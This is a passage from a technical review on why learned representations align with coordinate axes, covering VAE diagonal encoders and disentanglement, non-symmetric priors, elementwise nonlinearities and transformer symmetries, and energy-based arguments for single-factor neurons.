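The original orientation is slightly worse than the best one because its columns are not perpendicular: their inner product is 4 − 3 − 5 = −4. They span a parallelogram with squared area $50 \times 3 - (-4)^2 = 134$, which rotation does not change. Turning the latents by about 5 degrees makes the columns perpendicular and lowers the cost to $2\sqrt{134} \approx 23.2$. The noise in this example is unrealistically large for active latents, but a tighter budget would multiply all of these costs by the same factor.

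An encoder with a full covariance matrix could reach 23.2 in every orientation, by correlating the noise in the two latents. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, gives a general formula for what an encoder loses by being diagonal:

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_a \ln P_{aa} - \ln\det P\Big], \qquad P = I + \frac{J^\top J}{\tau^2}$$

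where $\tau$ is the scale of the decoder's noise. The loss is zero only if $P$ is diagonal, which again means that the columns of $J$ are orthogonal. When $\tau$ is small, the formula gives about 0.06 nats for the original orientation of the example and about 0.82 nats after the 45-degree rotation.

For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues vary only the noise levels and the local orientation at each data point. They prove that every local minimum of this problem is global, and that at these minima the decoder's Jacobian has orthogonal columns at every data point. In the proof, they minimise the sum of the logarithms of the losses caused by noise, which is not quite what a VAE minimises. They admit that this makes the argument indirect, although the result holds without the logarithm for any single data point.

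### From perpendicular columns to principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. A PCA decoder has orthogonal columns, but so do many other decoders. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, therefore call the earlier argument "technically incomplete" as a proof that linear VAEs perform PCA.

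They close the gap with another effect of the KL term, which gives each active latent a variance of 1 over the whole data set. In a linear decoder with orthogonal columns, the length of each column must then equal the standard deviation of the reconstructed data in that column's direction. Suppose the data have variances 4 and 1 along their principal directions. If the columns point along those directions, their lengths are 2 and 1, and the product of the lengths is 2. If the columns point at 45 degrees to them, the variance along each column is 2.5 and the product of the lengths is 2.5, so the loss from noise is 25% higher. Zietlow and colleagues prove that for linear models the principal directions always give the lowest loss.

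With a nonlinear decoder, the noise only reaches nearby points, so the latent axes depend on the variance around each point. A nonlinear VAE can therefore end up with different axes from those PCA finds in the whole data set.

### Removing the restriction

If the diagonal covariance matrix is responsible, alignment should disappear when the encoder can output a full one. Rolínek and colleagues tested this on dSprites, which contains small images of a single shape that varies in type, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. They also used two synthetic data sets made from the points of a square. For one, they doubled the length of one side and placed the square in three dimensions. For the other, they used a random nonlinear network to map the square into six dimensions.

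Their disentanglement score, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much better the best latent predicts each factor than the second-best latent does. They also measured a distance to orthogonality. At each data point, the decoder's Jacobian can be written as a rotation of the latents, followed by a separate stretch along each axis and a rotation in the output space. The distance measures how far the first rotation is from one that only reorders and flips the axes, so 0 means perfect alignment.

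| Disentanglement score / distance to orthogonality | dSprites | Flat square | Curved square |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal covariance | 0.33 / 0.76 | 0.99 / 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.18 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 / 1.73 | 0.71 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.55 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 / 1.62 | 0.71 / 0.33 | 0.59 / 0.54 |
| Random decoder | – / 1.86 | – / 0.79 | – / 0.89 |

On dSprites, the full-covariance model did about as badly as a plain autoencoder, which has no noise. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the two β-VAEs differ only in the covariance matrix. An ordinary VAE, with β = 1 and a diagonal covariance matrix, fell in between, with a score of 0.21 and a distance of 1.08. On the flat square, where there are only two latents, a model with no preferred orientation still scores 0.71, which is why the baselines are needed.

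The alignment was far from complete outside the flat square. On MNIST, the distance was 1.59 for an ordinary VAE, 1.93 for one with full covariance and 2.11 for a random decoder, so the ordinary VAE was only modestly better aligned than the other two.

Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, repeated the comparison of diagonal and full covariance on dSprites, with ten latents and a range of β values. The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two latents that carry the most information about each factor. With diagonal covariance, both the MIG and the orthogonality of the columns broadly increased with β. With full covariance, neither showed a clear trend.

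To test the orientation directly, Kumar and Poole generated data from two known latents with effects of different sizes, trained VAEs for varying lengths of time and measured the angle between the true and the learned latents. With a diagonal covariance matrix, the runs with the highest lower bounds all had the same orientation. In an experiment on MNIST, they let the noise be correlated within blocks of latents but not between them. Columns of the decoder's Jacobian then tended to be orthogonal if they belonged to different blocks but not if they belonged to the same one, as the mechanism predicts.

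### Equal variances and misleading ones

The mechanism works only if the latents have effects of different sizes. If the two columns in the worked example were perpendicular and equally long, they would stay that way under any rotation, and the noise penalty would never change. Rolínek and colleagues tested this with the flat square by varying the ratio of its side lengths. With equal sides, the linear β-VAE ended up in a different arbitrary orientation on each run, with an average score of 0.51 and a distance of 0.49. At a ratio of 1.2, the score was 0.76 and the distance 0.20. At 1.5, they were 0.98 and 0.01.

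The square has the same variance in every direction, but ICA could still find its sides because it searches for independence. Rolínek and colleagues take this as evidence that β-VAEs, like PCA, search for sources of variance rather than independent factors.

Even when the variances differ, the directions they pick out may not match the true factors. Zietlow and colleagues deliberately built data sets with such a mismatch. They trained a β-VAE many times on the same images and kept the most disentangled and the most entangled runs. They then trained another network to make small changes to the images, so that the entangled latents became better for reconstruction and the disentangled ones worse. The changes depended only on each image's true factors and left those factors the same. No pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites, or 0.175 on Shapes3D, a data set of simple rendered scenes.

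The MIG of the β-VAE fell from 0.23 to 0.07 on dSprites and from 0.60 to 0.09 on Shapes3D, close to the scores of a plain autoencoder on the original images (0.09 and 0.06). The three other VAE variants tested also got worse. SlowVAE, one of the three, learns from pairs of successive images and has a proof of identifiability, but its MIG on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.13. A method that uses the order of images in time and has no variational encoder scored about the same, 0.44 before and 0.47 after.

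Random noise of the same size serves as a control. On Shapes3D it did not harm the β-VAE, whose MIG was 0.66. On dSprites it lowered the MIG to 0.14 and hurt one other variant more than the designed changes did. The Shapes3D results are therefore more convincing. They suggest that VAEs did well on the standard benchmarks largely because their factors happen to coincide with local principal directions. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have this structure.

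The mechanism can also impose perpendicular directions on data that have none. Stühmer and colleagues generated two-dimensional data from three independent, heavy-tailed sources whose directions were not perpendicular. They started training from the true solution to rule out an unlucky starting point. With β = 1, the learned directions moved away from the true ones and became more nearly perpendicular. With β = 5, one source vanished and the other two became exactly perpendicular. They argue that the β-VAE amplifies a statistical bias of its training method, which is then presented as a feature. Such a representation may look disentangled even though it describes the data wrongly.

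### What orthogonality leaves out

Later work has made the link between the encoder's noise and the decoder more exact, and in doing so has helped to explain why the alignment is unreliable. Allen shows that the lower bound is highest when the encoder's covariance matrix for input $x$ satisfies

$$\Sigma_x^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\big[J_z^\top J_z - (x - d(z))^\top H_z\big]$$

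Here $d$ is the decoder, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its noise, and $J_z$ and $H_z$ contain the decoder's first and second derivatives at $z$. A diagonal encoder can satisfy the equation only if the expectation is diagonal. But the expectation is an average over the whole cloud and combines two terms that could offset each other, so the columns of the Jacobian need not be orthogonal at every point. The equation also does not constrain regions that the clouds do not reach. Allen suggests that this is why Locatello and colleagues found that disentanglement varies so much from run to run.

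The equation also suggests that β matters, because a larger β widens the clouds, so the constraint applies to more of the latent space and neighbouring clouds overlap. The evidence for this is mixed. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, used a different score on dSprites and found no gain from raising β with an isotropic prior. A large β also blurs the reconstructions. In Allen's experiments, lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training gave both sharp images and good disentanglement.

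Allen also argues that disentanglement requires more than orthogonal columns. He defines it as the distribution of the decoder's outputs splitting into independent factors, one for each latent. He proves that this happens exactly when the columns are orthogonal and the length of each column depends only on its own latent. Polar coordinates meet the first condition but not the second. Changing the radius and changing the angle move a point in perpendicular directions, but the same change of angle moves it further when the radius is larger. He also proves that a diagonal encoder encourages the second condition only approximately. In his experiments, the first derivatives did come closer to being diagonal than the second derivatives.

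Simon and colleagues attribute disentanglement in VAEs to the prior as well as the diagonal encoder. The prior favours latents that are independent over the whole data set, while the encoder favours latents with perpendicular effects around each data point. The ordinary flows in their experiments had only the pressure towards independence and failed to recover the factors. Simon and colleagues expect VAEs to fail when the factors are dependent, which would help explain why the successes come mostly from synthetic data.

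Kalinin extends the analysis to data that fall into distinct classes, such as different crystal structures seen under a microscope. In an idealised VAE with one typical example per class, the classes occupy separate regions of the latent space, with a narrow boundary between them. With a diagonal encoder and two latents, a boundary at 45 degrees to the axes gives a higher loss than one perpendicular to an axis. The difference is close to zero when the classes barely separate and approaches $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$, about 0.35 nats, when they separate sharply. Classes therefore tend to line up along the axes as well.

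Kalinin warns that this does not give each axis a single meaning. Using another latent adds to the loss, so the model can sometimes reach a lower loss by storing a class label on an axis that already represents something else. One latent might run from upright to slanted 0s, and then from upright to slanted 1s. That latent would represent both the digit and its slant, even though the effects of the latents could still be perpendicular everywhere.

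The diagonal restriction is a drawback for some purposes. *Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (2025) proves that a diagonal encoder pushes the decoder towards orthogonal columns, and suggests more flexible encoders instead. These can fit the true posterior more closely, but with an isotropic prior they also restore the freedom to rotate the latents.

### Priors that are not rotationally symmetric

A designer can also encourage aligned latents by choosing a prior that is not rotationally symmetric. Mathieu and colleagues compared several priors on dSprites, training 100 networks for each setting. Gaussian priors with a different variance for each latent gave better disentanglement than the isotropic prior at the same reconstruction quality, and learning the variances helped further. Priors made of independent Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian, also improved disentanglement,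 although the gain was smaller when the tails were very heavy.

The Gaussian result is surprising because unequal variances do not, in principle, remove the rotational ambiguity. Dividing each latent by its standard deviation turns the prior back into $N(0, I)$, and a flexible encoder and decoder can absorb this rescaling without changing either term of the lower bound. The gain presumably comes from the limits of real networks and their training. A Student-t prior does break the symmetry, since no rescaling makes it Gaussian.

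Stühmer and colleagues designed a prior for this purpose and called the resulting model ISA-VAE, after independent subspace analysis. It divides the latents into groups that are independent of each other, while latents within a group may depend on each other:

$$p(z) \;\propto\; \exp\Big[-\frac{1}{s}\sum_k\Big(\sum_{j \in \text{group } k}|z_j|^{p_k}\Big)^{p_0/p_k}\Big]$$

where $s$ sets the overall scale. If all the exponents are 2, this is an isotropic Gaussian. Exponents below 2 give a sharper peak and heavier tails, while those above 2 give a flatter distribution. The deviations from 2 were small. Stühmer and colleagues used $p_0 = 2.1$ and $p_k = 2.2$ on dSprites, and when they let training choose the $p_k$ on a data set of faces, the most common values were 1.95, 1.98 and 2.17.

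The exponents have to suit the data. The shape positions in dSprites fill a square evenly, and a flat prior fits that square best when its sides are parallel to the latent axes. A peaked prior fits it best when the square is rotated by 45 degrees, so each latent would mix the horizontal and vertical positions. A prior that breaks the rotational symmetry can therefore fix the wrong axes equally firmly.

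For each prior, Stühmer and colleagues picked a representative model from the better half of the runs on dSprites. At β = 1, the MIG was 0.20 with the new prior and 0.14 with the Gaussian one. At β = 2, it was 0.41 against 0.28, and the new prior also gave better reconstructions, but at β = 3 the two were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.47. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) objects that Stühmer and colleagues did not test ISA-VAE on synthetic data with known independent groups, the structure its prior assumes. It also objects that a prior fixed in advance may be too rigid.

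The encoder's noise can also be non-Gaussian while the prior stays Gaussian. Kumar and Poole point out that if this noise is independent across latents, the latents are not free to rotate even when its variances are equal, because rotating independent non-Gaussian variables makes them dependent. Under a further uniqueness condition, they prove that every rotation that mixes the latents then lowers the best achievable value of the β-VAE objective.

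## How elementwise nonlinearities single out the neuron axes

Neural networks usually have an elementwise nonlinearity, a function such as ReLU that acts on each coordinate separately. Rotating the coordinates before applying such a function generally gives a different result from rotating them afterwards. This difference is enough to distinguish the neuron axes from other directions, even though most networks have no noisy encoder or prior that could fix the axes of their layers.

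### What the next layer can undo

Between two linear layers, we can insert not just a rotation but any invertible matrix, and the next layer can undo it. With a nonlinearity $\sigma$ in between, we insert the matrix before $\sigma$ but can only correct for it afterwards. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, look for the invertible matrices $A$ that have a partner $B$, also invertible, such that

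$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for every } z$$

If $B$ exists, replacing $\sigma(W_1x)$ with $\sigma(AW_1x)$ and the next layer's matrix $W_2$ with $W_2B^{-1}$ leaves the network's function unchanged. The matrices $A$ for which such a $B$ exists form the symmetry group of $\sigma$. The neuron axes are architecturally privileged if every matrix in this group maps each neuron axis onto a neuron axis.

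| Function applied to each coordinate | Matrices that the next layer can undo |
|---|---|
| None (linear layer) | All invertible matrices |
| Power $x^d$, with $d \ge 2$ | Permutations with nonzero scalings |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Permutations with positive scalings |
| tanh | Permutations with sign flips |
| Sigmoid, GELU | Permutations only |

A permutation reorders the neurons, which any elementwise function allows. Which scalings are allowed depends on the function. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, but reversing the sign of the input does not reverse the sign of the output. Tanh allows sign reversal but not doubling, and Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, gives its allowed transformations as the permutations with sign flips. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, allows the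 same transformations as ReLU. For GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, *Relative Representations* (2024) gives the general form as a permutation times a diagonal matrix. Comparing slopes and curvatures at zero then rules out every scaling except 1.

Godfrey and colleagues give a small example with ReLU. Their matrix swaps two neurons and doubles one of them, turning $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_2, 2x_1)$. Applying ReLU after the matrix gives $(\text{ReLU}(x_2),\, 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1))$, the same result as applying ReLU first and then the matrix.

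A rotation by 45 degrees fails the test. It turns (0, 1) into (−0.71, 0.71), and ReLU then gives (0, 0.71). In the opposite order, ReLU leaves (0, 1) as it is and the rotation gives (−0.71, 0.71). The two results differ, but this does not quite settle the matter, because $B$ need not be the same matrix as $A$. Three inputs are enough to show that no $B$ will do:

| Input to the nonlinearity | ReLU alone | Rotation, then ReLU |
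|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.71) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |

To undo the rotation, the next layer would need a matrix that turns each entry in the right-hand column into the entry beside it. The last entry in that column is the sum of the other two, so the matrix would have to send it to (0, 0) + (0, 1) = (0, 1). The correct value is (1, 0), so no such matrix exists.

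ReLU singles out the neuron axes only because it sets negative coordinates to zero, which switches neurons off for some inputs. If every coordinate were positive both before and after a rotation, ReLU would change nothing, and the next layer could undo the rotation as in a linear network.

The result holds for nearly any elementwise function one might use. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, a 2024 paper on networks that process the weights of other networks, restates a general theorem from Godfrey and colleagues. As *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) gives it, the group contains only permutations times diagonal matrices if $\sigma$ is neither constant nor linear and is differentiable except at finitely many points. (A technical condition ensures that the group is well defined.)

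For ReLU, Godfrey and colleagues also prove a converse, that the group determines the axes. If all the matrices in the group preserve the same finite set of rays from the origin, each ray must lie along a neuron axis. Only the order and scale of the neurons remain undetermined, much as in the stronger identifiability results for latents.

### A map of the transformer

A transformer has several internal spaces, and elementwise functions act on only some of them. For each space, the table lists what happens to the coordinates and which changes of coordinates leave the model's outputs unchanged.

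| Space | Operation on the coordinates | Remaining freedom | Are single axes singled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Elementwise nonlinearity | Reordering, and rescaling for some functions | Yes |
| Gated MLP neurons | Elementwise nonlinearity and product | Reordering and rescaling | Yes |
| MLP outputs | Addition to the residual stream | Same as the stream | No |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Division by length | One rotation for the whole model | No |
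| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Subtraction of the mean, division by length | Rotations that fix the all-ones direction | No, but one other direction is |
| Queries and keys | Dot product | Any invertible matrix in each head | No |
| Queries and keys with rotary embeddings | Rotation of coordinate pairs | Rotation and rescaling within each pair | No, but planes are |
| Values | Weighted sum over tokens | Any invertible matrix in each head | No |

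The neurons of an ordinary MLP layer are the standard case of a privileged basis. Many newer models use a gated MLP instead, such as SwiGLU, which computes two vectors from the same input and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate:

$$\big[\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big]$$

Here $\odot$ is the elementwise product, and another matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, multiplies the result. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) gives two reasons why a rotation cannot pass through this layer: the function $\sigma$ is elementwise, and so is the product. The product alone would be enough. The elementwise product of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0, 0), but if we first rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, their product is (−0.5, 0.5), and no matrix can turn (0, 0) into that. We can still multiply a row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by any nonzero number and divide the matching column of $W_{\text{down}}$ by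 the same number without changing the layer's output. The number can be negative, so the sign of a gated neuron's activation is a matter of convention.

Bento and Seabra rotate activations to spread unusually large values over many coordinates, so that the numbers are easier to store with few bits. In the value space of attention, they can merge the rotation into the existing weights, which adds no running time. But in the gated MLP, the model has to perform the rotation every time it runs. At the dimensions of the language model LLaMA-2 7B, this added 3.2–5.1% to the running time of the MLP block.

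The output of an MLP layer lies in a different space from its neurons. It goes into the residual stream without another nonlinearity, so it can be rotated just as the stream can.

The argument for that freedom in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* left normalisation aside, but most transformers normalise the stream's vector before each layer. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is proportional to its length. Since rotation does not change the length, this division commutes with rotation, as *QuaRot* (2024) explains. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. These scales need not single out the axes, because the next matrix can absorb them without changing the function the model computes, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

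Dividing by length limits the allowed changes of basis to rotations, because stretching the space would change the lengths. All layers also add to the same stream, so one rotation runs through the whole model, as *ARO* (2026) describes. Using a different rotation in each block requires a change to the architecture. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking language models, inserts an extra matrix into each skip connection, the path that carries the stream past a layer.

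LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it rescales them, so (5, 1, 3) first becomes (2, −2, 0). *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows that this subtraction removes the vector's component along $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$. LayerNorm therefore singles out a direction, but that direction makes the same angle with every axis, so it does not help us read any particular coordinate. According to *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024), the stream can still rotate freely in the remaining $d - 1$ dimensions. *SliceGPT* removes this restriction by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

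Nothing in the architecture therefore favours individual coordinates of the residual stream. Some coordinates still stand out in trained models, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attribute this to Adam, the optimiser used in training.

In each head of an attention layer, every token has a query, a key and a value, which are vectors computed from the residual stream. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first token attends to the second. These dot products don't change if we multiply all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by the transpose of its inverse. The head then adds up the values of all tokens, weighted by attention, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. Each weight scales a whole vector, so multiplying all values by an invertible matrix multiplies their weighted sum by the same matrix, and we can adjust the output matrix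 to undo this.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes these as the only freedoms apart from reordering the heads, except at some exceptional settings of the weights. They don't include mixing coordinates from different heads, so the division into heads is built into the network, even though the coordinates within a head are arbitrary.

Rotary position embeddings, which most current language models use to keep track of word order, restrict how we can change the basis of the queries and keys. They group the coordinates into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. A change of basis preserves the attention scores only if its matrix commutes with all these rotations. Tran and colleagues prove that such a matrix can rotate and rescale each pair but cannot mix one pair with another.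 In a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from $128^2 = 16{,}384$ to 128. We can therefore ask what a pair of coordinates represents, but not what either coordinate represents alone. Rotary embeddings don't restrict the basis of the values. Sinusoidal position embeddings, an older method that adds a fixed vector to each input, don't restrict the basis of the queries and keys.

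### Do trained networks depend on their axes?

Singling out the axes does not force features to align with them, as the five-neuron networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* showed. The paper calls a privileged basis only a "minimal condition" for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. Whether features align with single neurons also depends on factors such as a penalty on activity. Experiments can at least show whether a trained network depends on its axes and whether different networks arrive at the same ones.

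Godfrey and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network to about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then multiplied the inputs of one layer's nonlinearity by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the data). In a convolutional network the coordinates are channels, each of which applies one filter across the image. The network lost much less accuracy when the matrix only reordered the channels and rescaled them by positive factors than when it rotated them randomly, as the symmetry group predicts.

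Brown and colleagues extended this work using a similar network that had reached 92% accuracy. They rotated the first layer, froze it and retrained everything after it, then did the same to the second layer, and so on. Errors increased with depth. They rose about as much when the early layers were instead left with random weights and only the rest were trained, so whatever the early layers had learned was of little use to the later ones in a different basis. Rotating just one layer also raised errors considerably, especially deep in the network and less so in the first few layers.

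Brown and colleagues conclude that the directions of individual neurons are significant. This is right if it means that the network's computation relies on them, but it does not follow that each neuron has one meaning. Rotating a layer of polysemantic neurons would disrupt the computation in the same way, because ReLU would then set different combinations of the features to zero.

### Do different networks find the same axes?

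If the task and the nonlinearity determined the best axes, two networks trained from different random weights should end up with the same neurons in a different order. Brown and colleagues tested this by pairing the neurons of two networks so that their activations agreed as closely as possible. The agreement score would be near 1 if the networks differed only in the order of their neurons, but it stayed well below 1 and hardly changed as they widened ResNet20, a standard image classifier, by a factor of up to 32.

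Wide networks seem to tolerate noise better, so averaging the weights of two of them can work without close agreement between their neurons. Earlier work had found that after reordering one network's neurons to match another's, researchers could average the two networks' weights with little loss of accuracy, especially in wider networks. This suggested that wide networks converge on the same neurons. But Brown and colleagues found that widening also helps without reordering, and even when one of the two networks is random. In all but the narrowest networks, pairs of trained networks agreed less than pairs of untrained ones.

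Godfrey and colleagues found more agreement between the axes of different networks. They connected the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a single trainable matrix, a technique called stitching. With an unrestricted matrix, the combined network was almost as accurate as the originals. When the matrix could only reorder channels and rescale them by positive factors, the combined network lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at every layer but one. A rank-one matrix did significantly worse, despite having almost twice as many adjustable numbers. The axes of the two networks therefore had much in common, although some information had to be mixed across channels to carry over.

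They also stitched vision transformers at the end of each block, where no nonlinearity acts on the coordinates. Reordering and rescaling led to large losses there. This fits the map above, in which a block's outputs have no privileged axes.

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared convolutional networks that differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training data. It measured how well the units of two networks matched as the basis gradually changed, and found that the original axes agreed more than chance would predict. This is compatible with the findings of Brown and colleagues, who used a different baseline. The neurons of two trained networks can match each other better than rotated mixtures would, and still match less closely than the neurons of two untrained networks. The evidence suggests that the neuron basis is not arbitrary, even though it is not unique.

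There is also a theoretical reason to expect some agreement. According to Yamins and Nayebi (2026), cited by de Varda and colleagues, networks with elementwise nonlinearities converge even at the level of single units when trained on the same hard task. The networks in Brown and colleagues' study were evidently far from full convergence.

Part of the disagreement seems to start in the early layers. Brown and colleagues copied the first blocks of one trained network into another, froze them and trained the remaining layers from new random weights. Copying two blocks was enough to make neurons in the later layers agree much more closely. This worked in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and in a vision transformer. Both have residual connections, which may carry the early layers' axes forward. Copying early blocks is a fairly easy way to keep the axes the same when comparing neurons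 across training runs.

### Removing the elementwise function

Godfrey and colleagues tested what the nonlinearity contributes by training a network without it. They used network dissection, which counts the units that respond to the image regions where a labeled concept appears. In a standard ResNet-50, an image classifier with a ReLU at the end of each block, fewer units matched a concept as they rotated the representation away from its own axes. In a version trained without that ReLU, the number of matching units did not fall under rotation. The number rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no nonlinearity at that point.

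This is good evidence that the advantage of single neurons over random directions depends on the nonlinearity. One weakness is that the two networks without it had far fewer interpretable units, so random directions had less room to score below single neurons. But one would also expect fewer interpretable units if nothing encouraged concepts to line up with the axes.

Bird removed the preference for axes while keeping the nonlinearity. The isotropic version of tanh shortens the whole vector instead of each coordinate:

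$$f_{\text{iso}}(x) = \tanh(\|x\|)\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

Isotropic tanh equals ordinary tanh along the axes but differs from it elsewhere. For example, ordinary tanh maps (2, 1) to (0.96, 0.76), turning the vector towards the diagonal, while isotropic tanh maps it to (0.87, 0.44), keeping its direction. Isotropic tanh commutes with any rotation, so rotating its input rotates its output in the same way, and the next layer can undo the rotation.

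Bird trained autoencoders with each function to reconstruct CIFAR images, and kept the rest of the network free of operations that favour particular axes. The layer under study had 18 neurons and came before any nonlinearity, so the function could not have shaped its outputs directly. For every pair of axes, Bird plotted the representations that lay close to the plane containing both axes. In all five networks with ordinary tanh, dense, narrow clusters formed during training, mostly along the axes or the diagonals between them. In the five isotropic networks, the representations stayed spread out, with no consistent alignment.

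In the ordinary networks, the number of points close to these planes rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 during training, counting an image once for each plane it was near. In the isotropic networks, it stayed at about 2,000. Comparing leaky ReLU with an isotropic counterpart showed a similar contrast, although leaky ReLU has little in common with tanh apart from being elementwise.

In deeper autoencoders, the isotropic networks did form some clusters, but these were generally away from the axes, and Bird thinks they reflect the data and the task. A few isotropic plots also showed faint concentrations on the axes. Bird attributes these to the plotting method, which counts the same points near an axis in several planes and so exaggerates chance fluctuations there. Similar spots appeared when Bird measured the same networks along rotated axes, which supports this explanation.

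An earlier experiment moved the special directions instead of removing them. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* describes autoencoders whose activation functions apply tanh along directions other than the neuron axes. One autoencoder, trained on handwritten digits, had 48 such directions in a layer of 24 neurons. After training, the representations clustered around the new directions and showed no alignment with the neuron axes. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that the nonlinearity causes the clustering, at least in small autoencoders.

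These results are weaker evidence about whether single neurons have meanings. The axes determine the position of a cluster on a diagonal as much as that of a cluster on an axis, but a diagonal cluster activates two or more neurons equally, so no single neuron identifies it. Bird also measured where representations gather, not what they represent, although *The Spotlight Resonance Method* does report some neurons that respond to a single category of image. The clustering may also harm performance, since the networks with stronger clustering tended to reconstruct the images less accurately in Bird's preliminary results.

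## What pushes single neurons towards single factors

An elementwise nonlinearity distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, but a network can still spread each factor over several neurons. Something in the data or the training objective has to make a code with one factor per neuron better than a mixed one. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) identifies two conditions from neuroscience that can do this: a biological neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. The rough counterparts in artificial networks are ReLUs, whose output is never negative, and penalties on large activations and large weights.

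### The cost of a higher baseline

Suppose two independent factors, $e_1$ and $e_2$, have mean zero and equal variance, and each ranges from $-a$ to $a$. A neuron that computes $0.8e_1 - 0.6e_2$ reaches $-1.4a$ when $e_1 = -a$ and $e_2 = a$, so the network has to add a baseline of $1.4a$ to keep its activity nonnegative. A neuron that computes $e_1$ alone has the same variance, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, but it needs a baseline of only $a$.

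A neuron's energy is the average of its squared activity, which equals its variance plus the square of its baseline. If the factors are uniform and $a = 1$, the variance is 1/3, so the mixed neuron has an energy of 0.33 + 1.96 = 2.29 and the unmixed one has 0.33 + 1 = 1.33. Rotating a pair of unmixed neurons gives the mixed neuron and a partner, $0.6e_1 + 0.8e_2$, which also needs a baseline of 1.4. The rotation therefore raises the pair's energy from 2.67 to 4.59. If activity could be negative, the baselines could be zero and the pair's energy would equal its total variance, which rotation doesn't change.

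The theorem extends this to any number of neurons and factors. Let $z = Me + b$, where $M_{jk}$ is the weight of factor $k$ in neuron $j$ and each factor has variance $\sigma^2$. Nonnegativity requires neuron $j$ to have a baseline of at least $a\sum_k |M_{jk}|$. With the lowest possible baselines and a total variance of $C$, the energy is

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 = \Big(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)C + a^2 \sum_j \sum_{k \neq l} |M_{jk}||M_{jl}|$$

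The double sum comes from squaring the baselines. If the total variance is fixed, the double sum is the only part of the energy that the network can reduce. It is zero only when no neuron has nonzero weights on more than one factor, so every minimum-energy code has at most one factor per neuron.

Fixing the variance prevents the network from reducing its energy by making all its neurons inactive, but the network can still drop factors. For example, a single neuron that codes one factor and carries all the variance also reaches the minimum. Several neurons may also code the same factor, so the theorem doesn't guarantee one neuron for each factor.

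### The corrected theorem

The other theorem replaces the variance condition with a task. The network now observes mixtures of the factors, $x = De$, and has to predict them exactly from its neurons through a linear read-out, $x = Wz + b_x$. In its corrected form, the theorem makes four assumptions about the mixtures and the code:

- The columns of $D$ are perpendicular and equally long.
- The sum of the squared read-out weights, $\|W\|_F^2$, has a fixed value.
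- Activity is nonnegative.
- Activity is a linear function of the factors plus a constant, $z = Me + b$.

With the same independent, bounded factors as before, each neuron in a minimum-energy code again represents at most one factor, and now each factor is also represented by at least one neuron. The network learns such a code without direct access to the factors.

The condition on $D$ means that the factors change the observations in perpendicular directions and by equal amounts. It holds approximately for random mixtures when there are many observed variables and few factors. When the effects are equal, the diagonal encoder of a VAE has no preferred orientation, as Rolínek and colleagues found with their flat square. Nonnegativity can therefore select axes even when differences in variance cannot.

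The published version of the theorem did not state the linearity assumption and required only that the read-out weights be finite. Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error. If the weights only have to be finite, the energy has no minimum, because halving every activity and doubling every read-out weight leaves the prediction unchanged and cuts the energy to a quarter, and this rescaling can be repeated forever.

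Linearity matters more for real networks. In the correction, Whittington and colleagues give a counterexample with two factors, each uniform between −1 and 1, and four ReLU neurons. The neurons output the positive and negative parts of $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Subtracting each negative part from its positive part gives back the two mixtures, so a linear read-out can recover both factors. Every neuron responds to both factors, yet none needs a baseline. The code's energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same read-out norm, and no nonnegative code with that norm has lower energy.

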